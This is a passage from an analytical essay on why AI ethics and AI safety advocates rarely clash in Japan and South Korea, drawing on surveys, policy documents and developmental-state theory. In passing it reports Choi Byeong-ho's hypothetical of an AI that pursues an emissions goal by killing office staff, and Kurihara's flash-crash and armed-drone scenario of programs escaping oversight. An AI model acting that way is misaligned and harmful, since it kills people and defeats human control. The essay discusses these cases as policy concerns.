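This idea conflicts with official policy. Under the 2019 principles, people should use AI as a tool, while Yamakawa argues that the time when humanity could control AI as "a mere tool" is ending. An ethics researcher could reasonably object that concern for the well-being of machines takes attention from people, and a safety researcher could object that pursuing symbiosis means giving up on control too early. Hardly anyone seems to have argued about this in public.

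*AI脅威論の正体と人とAIとの共生* (2021) ("What the AI threat really is, and coexistence between people and AI"), an article by Keio University AI researcher Satoshi Kurihara for a communications ministry journal, describes current AI as a tool, an extension of the pocket calculator. Kurihara thinks people who fear AI are often reacting to films or to robots that look alive. In his view, when AI takes someone's job, another person has used the tool to take it. He also attributes AI bias to people, because it enters through the data they create, select and label, and training then concentrates the bias.

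Kurihara does not conclude that the technology is safe. His main example is the flash crash, a sudden collapse in share prices. Suppose that many trading programs sell when prices fall sharply, and that a few also sell when words like "terrorism" become more common on social media. A burst of worrying posts makes those few programs sell, prices drop, and the others sell too. The market collapses even though each program does what its designer intended. Kurihara then asks the reader to imagine the same thing happening with a swarm of armed drones.

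He finds it odd to treat control as a problem peculiar to AI, since no engineer understands all the code in a modern operating system either. He thinks the realistic answer is to have AI monitor AI, which leaves people less and less room to intervene. He still wants Japan to develop autonomous AI, partly because it has not yet fallen behind in that field, and he compares the technology with nuclear power. His article treats bias, jobs, weapons and control as problems of one technology, which makes him hard to place in either the ethics or the safety camp.

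By 2025 the idea of partnership had reached the English-language press, in a Japan Times column describing a Japanese researcher's argument that the world's approach to AI safety depends on treating machines as something like valued colleagues. The column presented the two 2023 letters, on the pause and on extinction, as warnings from Silicon Valley. A Japanese or Korean signature on one of those letters, or on the international appeals of 2025, is evidence of one person's opinion but poor evidence of a domestic movement, because signing takes little effort and does not commit the signer to lobbying a ministry.

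### Two insiders on why Japan is passive

Yamakawa has tried to explain why so few people in Japan join him. In a comment on Kadoi's discussion, Yamakawa lists eight reasons:

- Polytheism and friendly robots in anime lead people to expect coexistence with AI and underestimate its risks.
- People practise *sontaku*, which means guessing what superiors want and keeping quiet about anything else.
- They prefer to discuss specific situations, such as a particular rule, over abstract possibilities.
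- Agile governance encourages flexible responses and so delays action on distant risks.
- Few people understand how feasible AGI is or how fast AI is improving.
- The risks are so large that they don't seem real.
- The debate takes place mostly in English.
- Other countries expect little of Japan, because it has a small presence in both the technology and the strategy for its risks.

This testimony deserves some weight because it comes from someone who has spent years trying to persuade his colleagues, but it isn't a measurement, and the reasons he gives vary in quality. People everywhere have trouble imagining enormous risks, so that can't explain a difference between Japan and Britain. Japanese illustrators and the union at IBM Japan complained loudly, so *sontaku* doesn't silence all criticism of powerful organisations. It might still matter inside ministries and research institutes, which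 employ more of the people who could speak about AGI. Opinion surveys can test the claims about religion and anime better than an insider can.

The last two reasons have more support. Conjecture found that the word "alignment" translates badly into Japanese, which made it harder to explain what a misaligned system would be, and Koskinen says that politicians who want to learn about the subject have too little to read in Japanese. On low expectations, one participant in Kadoi's discussion asked why anyone should promote alignment in Japan when the progress was coming from the United States. Hayashi himself says that Japan is not even on the track in the race to AGI. Foreign donors who think this way will spend their money elsewhere, but Yamakawa does not list funding among the reasons.

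The preference for specific situations seems to come partly from Harold Godsoe, a Tokyo lawyer and founding member of AI Safety Tokyo. Earlier in the same discussion, he argued that abstract arguments for AI safety are unlikely ever to take hold in Japan. From the same premises, he said, an abstract thinker finds a very small chance of some specific disaster and concludes that preventing it is urgent, while a contextual thinker finds a large chance of social disruption and concludes that people urgently need to gather information. Godsoe thinks most people in Japan reason in the second way. He would rather have both kinds of argument in circulation than convert anyone.

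He called this a hunch and admitted that it needed much more support. His comparison with Europe doesn't support it, because he cites bias and biometric surveillance as abstract issues that the EU regulates, yet both affect people in concrete ways, such as when a traveller's face ends up in a police database. Krakovna noticed the opposite tendency among researchers. She found the Japanese more willing than Westerners to discuss human-level AI and consciousness, which are among the most abstract topics in the field.

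Godsoe may nonetheless be right about officials. The Japanese cabinet's plan of July 2026 repeatedly mentions cyber attacks, malfunctions and terrorists, but not extinction. Another participant in the discussion thought that arguments grounded in experience of running a nuclear plant or an airline should do well in a country known for avoiding risk, but he had met nobody at the 2023 conference with that experience. Kurihara's argument about a flash crash is of this kind, and a government journal published it.

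### Professors and visitors in South Korea

South Korea has no documented counterpart to ALIGN. Student societies and reading groups may well exist with little public record, but the people known to speak about catastrophic risk are mostly professors and the head of the official institute.

One of the clearest public warnings came in November 2023 from Choi Byeong-ho, an AI expert at Korea University. In *The threat from AI is real* (정, 2023), he said that AI programs were developing so fast that complete human oversight was no longer possible. In his example, a system instructed to cut an office's carbon emissions sets itself smaller tasks, finds that the staff are the largest source of carbon, and decides to kill them.

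Choi was criticising the "allow first, regulate later" principle in the AI bills of the time, which Korean rights groups also opposed. In the same article, Lim Yun-jin of Sookmyung Women's University discussed biased data and the lack of any standard for removing it. Neither treated the other's subject as a distraction, and Choi also asked who should decide what counts as discrimination by an AI system. One newspaper interview is limited evidence, but it shows a Korean academic who worried about both runaway machines and discrimination and directed his criticism at government policy.

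Kilnam Chon of KAIST, a leading science university, has put existential risk into introductory teaching. Chon's *AI Safety* (2024) defines the field to include existential risk and gives a reading list of mostly American, British and Chinese material.

Foreign organisations have helped arrange several of the larger meetings. The American non-profit FAR.AI brought nearly 200 people to Seoul in July 2026 for a workshop on alignment, timed to coincide with a large machine learning conference, according to its *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*. That attendance does not indicate how many safety researchers Korea has. The British Embassy hosted a discussion of the International AI Safety Report in May 2026, according to KDI's *'2026 International AI Safety Report' Presentation and Discussion Event Held* (2026). Two Korean professors joined the panel, and a Korean edition with 26 domestic cases was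 in preparation. KAIST and New York University's bioethics centre held a summit in February 2026 where philosophers could answer engineers in person, according to Ryanna's *Reflections from the KAIST–NYU AI Governance Summit* (2026).

Kim Myuhng-joo, who directs South Korea's AI Safety Institute, was the Korean speaker at both the embassy and the FAR.AI workshop. He has worked on security and digital ethics for more than 30 years, according to Korea AISI's *AISI Leadership*, so the country's most prominent safety official is also an ethics advocate. When the institute opened, The Korea Times (2025) reported, he promised to help Korean companies compete "rather than working as a regulatory body". In October 2025 he told Yoo (2025) that safety institutes were turning from theoretical threats to dangers such as malicious use (*Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*).

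Kim made his most specific proposal at the FAR.AI workshop. He said that the amount of computation used in training, the main test for frontier AI in South Korea's rules, is a poor way to decide which systems need a mandatory safety evaluation. He would also consider what a system can do, how autonomous it is, which tools it can access, how widely people use it and how sensitive its field is. A small hiring program used nationwide might score higher on some of these measures than a huge unreleased model.

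## Public opinion, press coverage and the cultural explanation

Surveys only partly support the popular explanation that few people in Japan campaign on catastrophic risk because the Japanese are not afraid of AI. According to this explanation, people who grew up with Shinto shrines and friendly cartoon robots do not expect machines to turn on them. The Japanese worry about AI less than Americans do, but about as much as Germans do. South Koreans, whose officials insist that robots are tools, seem to worry less than either group, except when pollsters mention their jobs.

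### From Shinto to soft law

In its report on Japan's AI strategy, CSIS distinguishes two kinds of risk. "Real social risks" arise when people use a technology in ways that conflict with shared norms, such as safety and human rights. Every new technology brings such risks, which become visible as it spreads. The other risk is that today's AI will develop into AGI and threaten humanity's survival. CSIS considers this fear specific to AI and says it typically appears at the "hype" stage, just before a technology comes into wide use.

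Social risks and the risk of extinction lead to different rules. A society can deal with social risks one at a time, as Japan did when it changed its safety rules in 2020 to allow driverless vehicles on public roads. Fear of extinction creates pressure to regulate developers in advance, under the precautionary principle that a grave enough threat justifies action before it is proven. CSIS says the Japanese public does not share this fear, and that researchers in Japan attribute the difference to religion and popular culture, among other things. As a result, hardly anyone in Japan discusses strict advance rules for all sectors, and the government can rely on soft law. CSIS also says such rules would be hard to enact in the Japanese legal system, but it treats the lack of fear as the main reason they are rarely discussed.

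CSIS uses the cultural explanation only to account for soft law, but extending it would also explain the weak rivalry. If people do not fear extinction, they will not found organisations to prevent it, and ethics researchers will have no one to accuse of distracting the public. This version of the explanation is fairly strong because it does not assume that Japanese people are unusually polite or dislike open conflict. It is also consistent with the disputes between AI companies and illustrators and voice actors, which were over social risks rather than extinction.

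By CSIS's own account, however, the Japanese public was not very interested in AI ethics before ChatGPT either. Officials still wrote several sets of ethics guidelines and put ethics researchers on their committees, so public indifference can't be the whole reason that AI safety got little official attention.

### Tools and partners

*Perspectives and Approaches in AI Ethics* (Gal, 2019) offers a scale for comparing the region's cultures, ranging from treating AI and robots as tools to treating them as partners.

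Japan is towards the partner end. Heath's (2020) summary of the chapter for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists some of the evidence. Generations of Japanese children have grown up with the cartoon robots Astro Boy (first seen in 1952) and Doraemon (1969). SoftBank marketed its humanoid robot Pepper as a friend, a sibling and a potential love interest. Some people have held religious rites for Aibo, Sony's robot dog, when it broke down. Gal traces these rites to the Shinto belief that spirits can live in objects and to the Buddhist belief that objects share the character of the Buddha.

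Gal puts South Korea towards the tool end because its official texts place people clearly above machines. For example, KAIST's code of ethics, written in 2018 after protests about its work on autonomous weapons, requires AI to follow people's intentions as well as their explicit requests. If several people are involved, the AI should follow the one with the highest priority or the closest relationship. Gal points out that this could reinforce existing hierarchies and discrimination, whereas a Korean government agency issued guidelines the same year asking developers to remove bias. Trying to keep machines obedient, which is a safety concern, can therefore create an ethical problem about whom they obey.

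The scale gives the cultural explanation less support than it first seems to. Popular culture and policy diverge in both countries. Korean television dramas cast robots as relatives and lovers, while Japan's official principles have moved towards the tool end of the scale, so something other than popular culture must be shaping policy. People can also feel affection for a robot dog and still fear a superintelligence. Yamakawa includes friendly robots in anime among his reasons for Japanese passivity, but he wants partnership with AI because he expects people to lose control of it.

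Most Japanese people do not expect the closest kind of partnership. Jiji Press' *1 in 4 Believes AI Could Replace Friends, Family* (2026) describes a survey in which 24.9% of respondents thought more advanced AI would replace their friends and families, and 65.1% did not. About three in ten respondents in every age group under 60 expected it. The question was about what people expected, not what they wanted, so it is only a rough check on Gal's scale.

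### How worried people are

An early international survey gave reason to doubt that the Japanese are relaxed about dangerous machines. Yuko Ikkatai and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 people each in Japan, the United States and Germany, and published the results in September 2022, three months before ChatGPT. They described four uses of AI and asked about ethical, legal and social concerns for each: a computer-generated singer, shopping, autonomous weapons and crime prediction.

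According to Kavli IPMU's press release *Researchers develop a new way to see how people feel* (2022), the results varied with the scenario. Americans and Germans were more concerned than the Japanese about the ethics and social effects of the singer. On autonomous weapons, the Japanese were the most concerned about legal and social issues, and they tied with the Germans as the most concerned about ethical ones. The release is inconsistent on crime prediction, with the Japanese more concerned in the summary and the Americans more concerned in the detailed results. A weapon that chooses its own targets is the scenario closest to a severe accident or loss of control, so a Japanese trust in machines, if it existed, should have shown up there.

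The best recent comparison is *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Interviewers telephoned nationally representative samples in Japan and South Korea between January and April 2025 and asked how "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life" made people feel. The American figures come from Pew's own panel, which answered the questions about feelings and awareness in June and the one about trust in March.

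| Share of adults | Japan | South Korea | Germany | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 28% | 16% | 29% | 39% | 50% |
| Equally concerned and excited | 55% | 61% | 53% | 46% | 38% |
| More excited than concerned | 16% | 22% | 17% | 13% | 10% |
| Have heard or read a lot about AI | 53% | 21% | 51% | 41% | 47% |
| Trust their own country to regulate AI | 41% | 55% | 70% | 57% | 44% |

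CSIS is right that the Japanese are less concerned than Americans, and they are also less concerned than the British. But the Japanese and German figures are nearly identical, at 28% and 29%, and Shinto and Astro Boy don't explain German attitudes. The two countries could have similar figures for different reasons, but anyone who attributes Japan's to religion needs a separate explanation for Germany's.

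South Korea is a bigger problem for the cultural explanation. It had the lowest share of mainly concerned people among the 25 countries, although Gal places it closer than Japan to the view of machines as tools. If seeing machines as partners reduces fear, Japan should have had the lower share. CSIS suggests that Japanese attitudes may resemble those in China, India and other Asian countries. That would fit the results for South Korea and for India, where 19% were mainly concerned, but not for Indonesia, where 32% were. It would also mean that beliefs specific to Japan explain little about Japanese attitudes to AI.

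In Japan, 53% had heard a lot about AI, the highest share in any of the 25 countries, so unfamiliarity does not explain Japanese calm. In South Korea the share was only 21%, with a wide gap between adults under 35 (52%) and those aged 50 or over (6%). South Koreans who had heard a lot were about twice as likely to be mainly excited as those who had heard a little (39% against 19%), according to a separate chapter by Poushter and colleagues, *Concern and excitement about AI*. People who like AI probably read more about it, so this does not prove that information makes people enthusiastic. But the news that had reached South Koreans by early 2025 does not seem to have frightened them much.

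The evidence supports the step from low fear to soft law even less. South Korea had passed a law with fines and a clause on frontier models two weeks before Pew began its interviews, yet its public was the least concerned of all those surveyed. The law is unlikely to have reduced concern so quickly, since few South Koreans had heard much about AI. Japan, where more people were concerned, was preparing a law without penalties. Japanese policy also changed while the culture stayed the same. The governing party proposed notification rules for advanced models in February 2024, but a year later the idea had been dropped. Low public fear may have made the rules easier to drop, but it can't explain why the party proposed them.

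### Risks that nobody has imagined

The social psychologist Tetsushi Tanibe looked more closely at what worries people in Japan about AI in *人工知能の開発・利用に関するリスク認知調査* (2026) ("A survey of risk perceptions about the development and use of AI"). Waseda University published the survey in March 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. The 1,000 respondents, aged 20 to 69, answered online and came from a survey company's panel rather than a random sample. About 35% had used generative AI, compared with 27% in the government's national figures for that year. Tanibe warns that such a panel probably leans towards people comfortable with technology, and that its percentages are not good estimates for the whole population.

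When asked whether AI brings more good or more harm, 46.0% of respondents chose good, 16.2% chose harm, and more than a third were in the middle. Respondents rated AI above nuclear power, genetically modified crops and laboratory-grown meat, but below space exploration.

Respondents then said how far they agreed that AI's spread would have each of six consequences. Five were unemployment, too much trust in AI, a decline in people's intellectual abilities, weaker human relationships and damage to human dignity. The sixth, that AI would bring risks nobody had imagined, drew the most agreement, at 65.8%. Tanibe thinks this is because AI is new, and people seem to worry more about not knowing what will happen than about any particular harm.

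The worry about unforeseen risks spans both AI ethics and AI safety. Such a risk might be a model that escapes control or an unfair use of medical records that nobody has yet tried. This worry is hard to reconcile with the idea of a trusting public. People who knew more basic science, or took more interest in it, were somewhat more likely to expect unforeseen risks. Neither factor had a significant effect on the other five worries. Together, the traits Tanibe measured accounted for only about 11% of the variation in answers about unforeseen risks.

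Respondents mostly thought of AI as a machine that follows rules and makes few mistakes, and far fewer thought it could adapt or cope with the unexpected. This is nothing like Doraemon, and in Gal's terms it is a tool. Those who saw AI most strongly as a rule-follower were also the most likely to expect unforeseen risks. Tanibe interprets this to mean that they imagine AI sticking to its rules in situations the rules do not fit. That is close to safety researchers' worry about badly specified objectives, and it doesn't require believing that machines will develop a will of their own.

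The survey contains one question about AGI, and its result is the best support here for CSIS. Respondents leaned towards saying that developers should pursue a single system that performs many kinds of intellectual work, with an average answer of 3.58 on a scale from 1 (should not) to 5 (should). They were keener on AI that can explain its decisions, at 3.70, and less keen on AI that makes moral judgments, at 3.29. But Tanibe described the general system only by contrast with programs that do one job, such as translation or driving, so respondents could approve of it as a convenience without considering whether it might become more capable than people or resist their control.

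### The case that the Japanese are pessimists

In March 2026 the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Tokyo institution that works on international affairs, published *AI Pessimism in Japan*, which gives nearly the opposite account of Japanese opinion. It draws mainly on a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos of more than 23,000 adults in 32 countries, including about 1,000 in Japan. Japanese respondents doubted that AI would improve their own lives or society. They were slightly less pessimistic than in 2022. Their answers resembled those in several Western countries and were far more pessimistic than those elsewhere in Asia.

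The article proposes three causes. The first is the state of the economy, because people who expect little from the future tend to see a new technology as a threat to their jobs. The article cites research by Masayuki Morikawa showing that younger workers and those on insecure contracts fear this most. It also cites *We Mostly Think Alike*, a comparison of Sweden and Japan by Anders Persson and colleagues, in which people who feared that AI would replace them viewed the technology more negatively. The study's title suggests that attitudes in the two countries are largely similar, which would weaken a cultural explanation of Japanese attitudes.

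Distrust is another likely cause. Japan's government and large companies are promoting AI, and the public trusts neither very much. The same distrust had already slowed adoption of a national identity card. Pew's results fit this explanation. Only 41% of Japanese respondents trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, compared with a median of 55% across the 25 countries, and 21% of Japanese respondents were not sure.

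The remaining cause is that relatively few people in Japan use AI. An OECD survey found that about 19% of Japanese employees used it at work, compared with 30 to 55% in the other countries with comparable data. Among people who did not use AI, 40% said they had no need for it and slightly more said they did not know how. The foundation admits that pessimism may also reduce use, because pessimists have less reason to try AI.

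The article also mentions an April 2023 Kyodo News poll in which nearly 70% of respondents wanted AI development to be regulated. This is more direct evidence against CSIS's argument than any general measure of pessimism, because CSIS infers from the lack of fear that there is little demand for advance regulation. Respondents may have had privacy or copyright in mind rather than extinction. But if officials had simply been following public opinion, they would have had a reason to write stricter rules.

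### Calm and gloomy at once

CSIS calls the Japanese relatively optimistic about AI, while the Sasakawa Peace Foundation calls them strikingly pessimistic. Both can find supporting figures because pollsters ask different questions. In the surveys the foundation uses, respondents say whether they agree that AI will improve the economy, the job market or their own lives. Those who expect AI to make no difference will not agree, which makes the public look more pessimistic. Pew asks whether people are more concerned or more excited about AI. The same respondents can answer that they feel both equally, and so appear calm compared with Americans who are mainly worried.

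Ipsos (2026) found more direct evidence of this in its latest survey. People in many Asian countries are both highly excited and considerably nervous about AI, while Australians and New Zealanders are much more nervous than excited. The Japanese are relatively low on both measures, so they are better described as lukewarm than as optimistic or pessimistic.

Low use probably contributes to Japan's lukewarm average opinion of AI, because people who have no use for a technology have little reason to feel strongly about it. In Jiji's August 2026 survey, 30.8% of respondents used generative AI. Users tend to be more positive. In February 2026, Japan's Consumer Commission, an advisory body on consumer policy, surveyed 1,442 users aged ten and over, and more than half said they trusted generative AI. The commission recruited equal numbers of men and women from each age group, so its results do not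 represent the average user, but they do suggest a large difference in opinion between users and everybody else.

Economic worry can also lead people to give negative answers about AI. A worker on a short-term contract may doubt that AI will improve the job market because nothing else has improved it. In a table of survey results, that answer looks like fear of AI, although it is mostly a judgment about employers and the economy.

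Many South Koreans are excited about AI but worried about its effect on jobs. In the Ipsos survey, 74% were excited about AI, but only 14% thought it would improve the job market and 55% thought it would make it worse. In an S&P Global (2026) survey of internet users, 67% in South Korea agreed that they were afraid of losing their jobs to AI one day, compared with 45% in the United States. South Koreans looked the least concerned in Pew's survey, but they look much more frightened than Americans when asked about work. The samples differ and the surveys were about a year apart, but the reversal is so large that the wording of the questions probably explains much of it.

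It also shows that using AI doesn't remove the fear of it. In a separate survey of adult internet users in South Korea, S&P Global found that 79% used AI tools in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2024. Jiji's figure for Japan covers only generative AI and includes people who are not online, so the two are not strictly comparable, but South Koreans clearly use AI far more. They have become excited about AI but not confident that their jobs are safe. If Japan's government gets people to use AI more, the public may become both more enthusiastic and more worried.

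South Korean surveys give a similar picture. The pollster Hankook Research (한국리서치) questioned 1,000 adults online in June 2025 for its *2025년 인공지능 인식조사* (2025) ("2025 survey of perceptions of AI"). The survey found both hope and worry about AI, and a feeling that the country was not well enough prepared for its potential risks. The sample matched the population by region, sex and age, but the pollster reports that only 2.8% of the people it invited completed the survey. Those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

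In the summer of 2024, MSIT had put similar questions to 765 people online. About six in ten saw more benefit than risk in AI, according to Daum's *Six out of 10 Koreans believe AI brings more benefits than risks*. Asked about potential risks, 18.5% named harm from malfunctions and other technical errors, and 18.3% named malicious use. Both are safety problems in at least the broad official sense, and malicious use can also be one in the narrow sense. The headline about benefits suited MSIT, which was trying to get its AI law passed that summer and wanted the public to accept AI.

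### Questions about extinction

CSIS's central claim is about fear of AGI and human extinction, but most of these surveys measure other attitudes. Pew's published questions on AI cover awareness, feelings about daily life and trust in regulators. Tanibe asked about general AI but not about losing control of it, and Ikkatai's team came closest by asking about autonomous weapons. A person can be relaxed about AI in daily life and still think that a future system might kill everyone, or worry a lot about their job without taking extinction seriously. The low concern in Pew's survey, in both Japan and South Korea, is therefore weak evidence for CSIS's claim about existential risk.

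*AGI 안전 및 거버넌스 관행(practice)에 관한 국내외 전문가 인식 비교* ("Comparing Korean and foreign experts' views on AGI safety and governance practices"; 정, 2024) describes an expert survey at the state-funded laboratory that now houses South Korea's AI Safety Institute. Korean experts chose the greatest threat to humanity's survival from a list of five. They weighed AGI's benefits against its risks on a seven-point scale and could select up to three reasons for considering it risky. They also gave their views on about 50 practices for AI companies, including testing for dangerous capabilities and pausing the training of dangerous models.

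Asking experts makes sense if the purpose is to understand the rivalry. Researchers and campaigners carried on the 2023 quarrel without needing a frightened public. Japan's safety groups also exist despite the public's supposed calm, and a shortage of money limits them more obviously than hostile opinion does. Public fear could still matter indirectly, by bringing volunteers and small donations or by making politicians more responsive. To find out how much it matters, a pollster would have to ask people in Tokyo, Seoul, London and New York the same questions about how likely they think extinction or permanent loss of control is, and whether governments should spend money on preventing it that could otherwise go to addressing present harms.

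### What people read about AI

People may be calm about extinction from AI because they seldom read about it, rather than because of their culture or religion. Hoes and Gilardi found that reading five headlines made Americans and Britons think AI more capable of causing catastrophe, so a country whose newspapers rarely print such headlines might have a calmer public for that reason alone. Pew asked people how much they had heard about AI but not what they had heard, so its survey doesn't show whether they had read about extinction.

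The best-known reporting that changed the debate in Japan and South Korea was about present harms. Japanese journalists exposed Rikunabi's scores for job applicants and JR East's use of station cameras, and Korean journalists exposed the airport face database and the deepfake chatrooms. Warnings about catastrophe also appeared, such as Choi Byeong-ho's 2023 interview about AI that escapes human oversight. But people remember these stories because they had consequences, so we can't tell from them how often newspapers printed each kind of story or quoted safety researchers, or whether they presented experts on the two subjects as opponents.

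Counting Japanese articles about AI safety would be difficult. If reporters use the term as broadly as officials do, a search for it would also return stories about drones, farm data and trademark law. The *Yomiuri*, *Nikkei* and *Asahi* also have a reason to treat copyright as the most urgent AI problem, because all three have sued Perplexity over its use of their articles. Journalists often write about things that do not help their employers, so whether the lawsuits affect their choice of stories would have to be measured.

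The autumn of 2026 was a good time for such a study. In September an online panic began after millions of people learned that leading AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of human extinction, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Some of these researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or 20%, and some much higher. A resignation post by Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, drew a huge audience. Two months later, South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee set up its task force on superintelligence, though the timing alone does not show a connection to the panic.

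Pew and Tanibe finished their interviews well before all this. If religion and fiction protect the Japanese from fear of extinction, new surveys should show that the warnings affected Japanese readers less than American readers, even when both had read the same coverage. If the Japanese had not heard the warnings before, the gap should shrink as the coverage reaches them.

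## Does the developmental state explain the weak rivalry?

Political scientists have long treated Japan and South Korea as model developmental states, in which officials steer private industry towards national growth. This is probably not enough to explain the weak rivalry, because the American and British governments promote AI too, and the rivalry arose in their countries. Still, it describes AI policy in Tokyo and Seoul fairly well. If officials run AI policy for the sake of growth, people who worry about discrimination and people who worry about catastrophe both have to argue with those officials, and they may have little energy left for fighting each other.

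### What the theory says

The political scientist Chalmers Johnson developed the idea in *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982), a history of the Ministry of International Trade and Industry, which became METI in 2001. In his account, Japanese officials decided which industries the country needed and helped companies build them, while American officials set the rules of competition and left the choice of industries to the market. A small elite bureaucracy made Japan's choices, and politicians shielded it from groups that wanted something else. In the 1950s the ministry controlled companies' access to foreign currency and foreign technology. Later it relied more on "administrative guidance", meaning requests without legal force that companies usually followed because they would need the ministry's goodwill again.

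Alice Amsden's *Asia's Next Giant* (1989) did the same for South Korea. Amsden, an economist, described a state that gave companies cheap loans and protection from imports but demanded results in return, above all exports. Companies that performed badly could lose this support. She thought this discipline explained why South Korean subsidies produced competitive companies when subsidies in many other poor countries did not.

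The sociologist Peter Evans then asked how officials could work closely with companies without being controlled by them. In *Embedded Autonomy* (1995), which compares the computer industries of South Korea, Brazil and India, he argued that officials need close ties to business, to learn what is feasible, and a professional bureaucracy with its own goals. South Korean officials had close ties to business but hardly any to unions or other social groups. This part of the theory matters most for AI, because ethics and safety advocates are among those left out.

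Critics doubted that officials were ever so firmly in charge. Richard Samuels, who studied Japan's energy industries, found that ministries bargained with companies, which often got their way. Other scholars argue that both countries have since moved away from the model. South Korea became a democracy in the late 1980s, closed its economic planning board in 1994, and opened its financial markets further after the 1997 crisis. Japanese ministries lost many of their old controls, and much of their prestige during the long stagnation after 1990. Evans had expected something like this, because a successful developmental state creates companies strong enough to ignore it. Elizabeth Thurbon disagrees about South Korea, arguing in *Developmental Mindset* (2016) that its officials kept their old way of thinking and went back to steering finance into chosen industries.

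Today's AI officials fit the theory only in part. According to CSIS, only two Japanese ministries, METI and the communications ministry (MIC), have any expertise in AI, and even theirs is limited. The Cabinet Office, which writes strategies for the whole government, borrows staff for short periods, mostly from those two ministries, so METI's outlook probably influences its plans. But METI can no longer withhold foreign currency from a company that ignores its guidelines. *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*, a commentary from the American institute National Bureau of Asian Research, attributes the success of Japanese soft law partly to cooperation between government and industry. That cooperation sounds like the close ties Evans described, though officials seem to lack much of the power Johnson described.

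In South Korea the ties are closer. Jiyeun Chang of the Korea Labor Institute reports in *The Lee Jae-myung Administration's Artificial Intelligence Promotion Policy* that President Lee made the director of LG's AI research institute his science minister, and the head of an AI centre at Naver his senior secretary for AI. Lee evidently wanted their expertise, but it is unclear whether a government staffed this way could discipline LG or Naver the way officials in Amsden's account disciplined exporters.

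### How growth might quieten the quarrel

Johnson, Amsden and Evans were not writing about AI ethics, so the link to the rivalry has to be built from their work. It would go roughly like this:

1. The main political parties agree that AI is for economic growth.
2. A ministry whose job is to promote industry runs AI policy.
3. Experts gain influence mainly by sitting on councils that officials appoint.
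4. Officials value ethics and safety as ways of getting people to trust AI and use it.
5. The main dispute is therefore between promotion and protection, and ethics and safety advocates find themselves on the same side.

If the developmental state explains the weak rivalry, official plans should justify protection as useful for adoption. Ethics and safety advocates should both complain about ministries and companies, and seldom about each other. Developmental states should have weak rivalries, and the rivalry should fade in a country that turns towards growth. The explanation is doubtful if a government promotes AI in much the same way and the two camps still fight, if the rivalry is just as weak where officials keep advocates off the councils, or if the weak rivalry has a simpler cause, such as one camp barely existing.

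The argument is weakest where it infers that the two groups are at peace because both are neglected. Groups with a common opponent can still quarrel, as American ethics and safety advocates did in 2023 even though both wanted binding rules on AI companies. If a ministry gives each group very little, they might even compete harder for what it does give.

### Evidence for the explanation

The Japanese government does justify protection as a means to growth. In its July 2026 plan, the Cabinet Office calls the use of AI agents "a matter directly linked to national strength" and gives the purpose of AI governance as supporting "a virtuous cycle of AI deployment and technological innovation". To set an example, the government has given its own generative AI service to 180,000 public employees. The plan also aims to make Japan indispensable to other countries in semiconductors, equipment and materials,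 an ambition similar to that of the officials Johnson described. CSIS's *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action* reports that officials are rewriting older rules so that they do not burden AI development. These measures all serve the goal of making Japan the most AI-friendly country in the world.

A much-quoted count seems to show that Japanese strategists cared little about governance before ChatGPT. Tagui Ichikawa, a Hitotsubashi University professor who wrote the CSIS report on Japan's governance strategy, found that governance took up 65% of the European Union's 2020 white paper on AI, 26% of the American government's AI website, 24% of Britain's 2021 strategy, and 2.5% of Japan's 2022 strategy.

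The CSIS report labels these figures as shares of sentences, but they are mostly shares of pages. Ichikawa (2023) explains the method in an earlier working paper, *世界の人工知能（AI）ガバナンス制度の進化メカニズム* ("How the world's AI governance systems evolve"). Ichikawa added up the pages in chapters on governance, trust or ethics and divided by the length of the whole document. For the American website, Ichikawa used the amount of text instead of pages. The count left out remarks about governance in other chapters. Japan's section on ethics filled less than a page, which Ichikawa rounded up to one. Research on trustworthy AI counted as governance for the United States but as research for Japan, because the two governments had filed it under different headings. European officials were preparing a law at the time, so they wrote more about rules.

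The gap is too wide for these choices to account for all of it, but it is still weak evidence for the developmental-state explanation in particular. Ichikawa attributes the gap mainly to a lack of public demand for AI rules. Any theory about both countries also needs a comparable figure for South Korea, and there is none. Britain devoted about a quarter of its strategy to governance and still had a quarrel two years later. Japan's figure is also out of date, since governance is now one of the four sections of measures in its 2026 plan.

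South Korea's government wants the country to be one of the world's top three AI powers. Jiyeun Chang reports that AI comes first in its programme for an "innovation economy", which has four parts: infrastructure, education and the spread of AI through industry, AI in government, and "securing AI safety and trust". Safety is thus part of economic policy. The government plans a fund of more than 100 trillion won over five years for AI and other strategic industries, and its 2026 budget proposal included 10.1 trillion won for AI. The budget figure is more than 600 times the 15.2 billion won (about $10 million) that the Korea Economic Institute's *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI* mentions for developing safety technology, though the two figures may cover different years.

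As the theory predicts, Korean critics object to the priority given to economic growth. A speaker at RightsCon, a digital rights conference, said that AI policy reflected a wider habit of putting control and economic growth ahead of transparency and ethics, according to Open Net Korea's *Data Privacy in the Era of AI*. In *Why do South Koreans love AI so much?* (2026), Jeon, a scholar at KAIST, similarly says that the growth agenda leaves little room for ethical reflection. *Defining risk in AI legislation* (2024), by the researcher Jongheon Kim, traces the trouble over Korea's AI bills to the country's habit of treating information technology as an engine of growth. Kim argues that politicians and officials presented promotion and regulation as an either-or choice between staying competitive and preventing harm. In a debate framed that way, people who want bias audits and people who want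 tests for dangerous capabilities will both look like opponents of competitiveness.

Most of these critics never faced an organised safety camp, so they could hardly have blamed one. Esa Koskinen of AI Safety Tokyo provides better evidence, because he works where safety advocates know the ethics researchers and still blames METI for the lack of money.

### Chang's comparison with the 1970s

Chang Yeo-kyung of the Institute for Digital Rights is the clearest Korean advocate of the historical argument. She told the Heinrich Böll Foundation that the government's approach to AI resembles "a more polished version" of the development model of the 1970s and 1980s. In those decades, South Korea imported advanced technology from richer countries and grew quickly as a subcontractor to their industries, and human rights suffered as a result. She says the country learned through democracy to value social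 dialogue and to hold companies responsible for human rights, and that the government is now pushing both aside.

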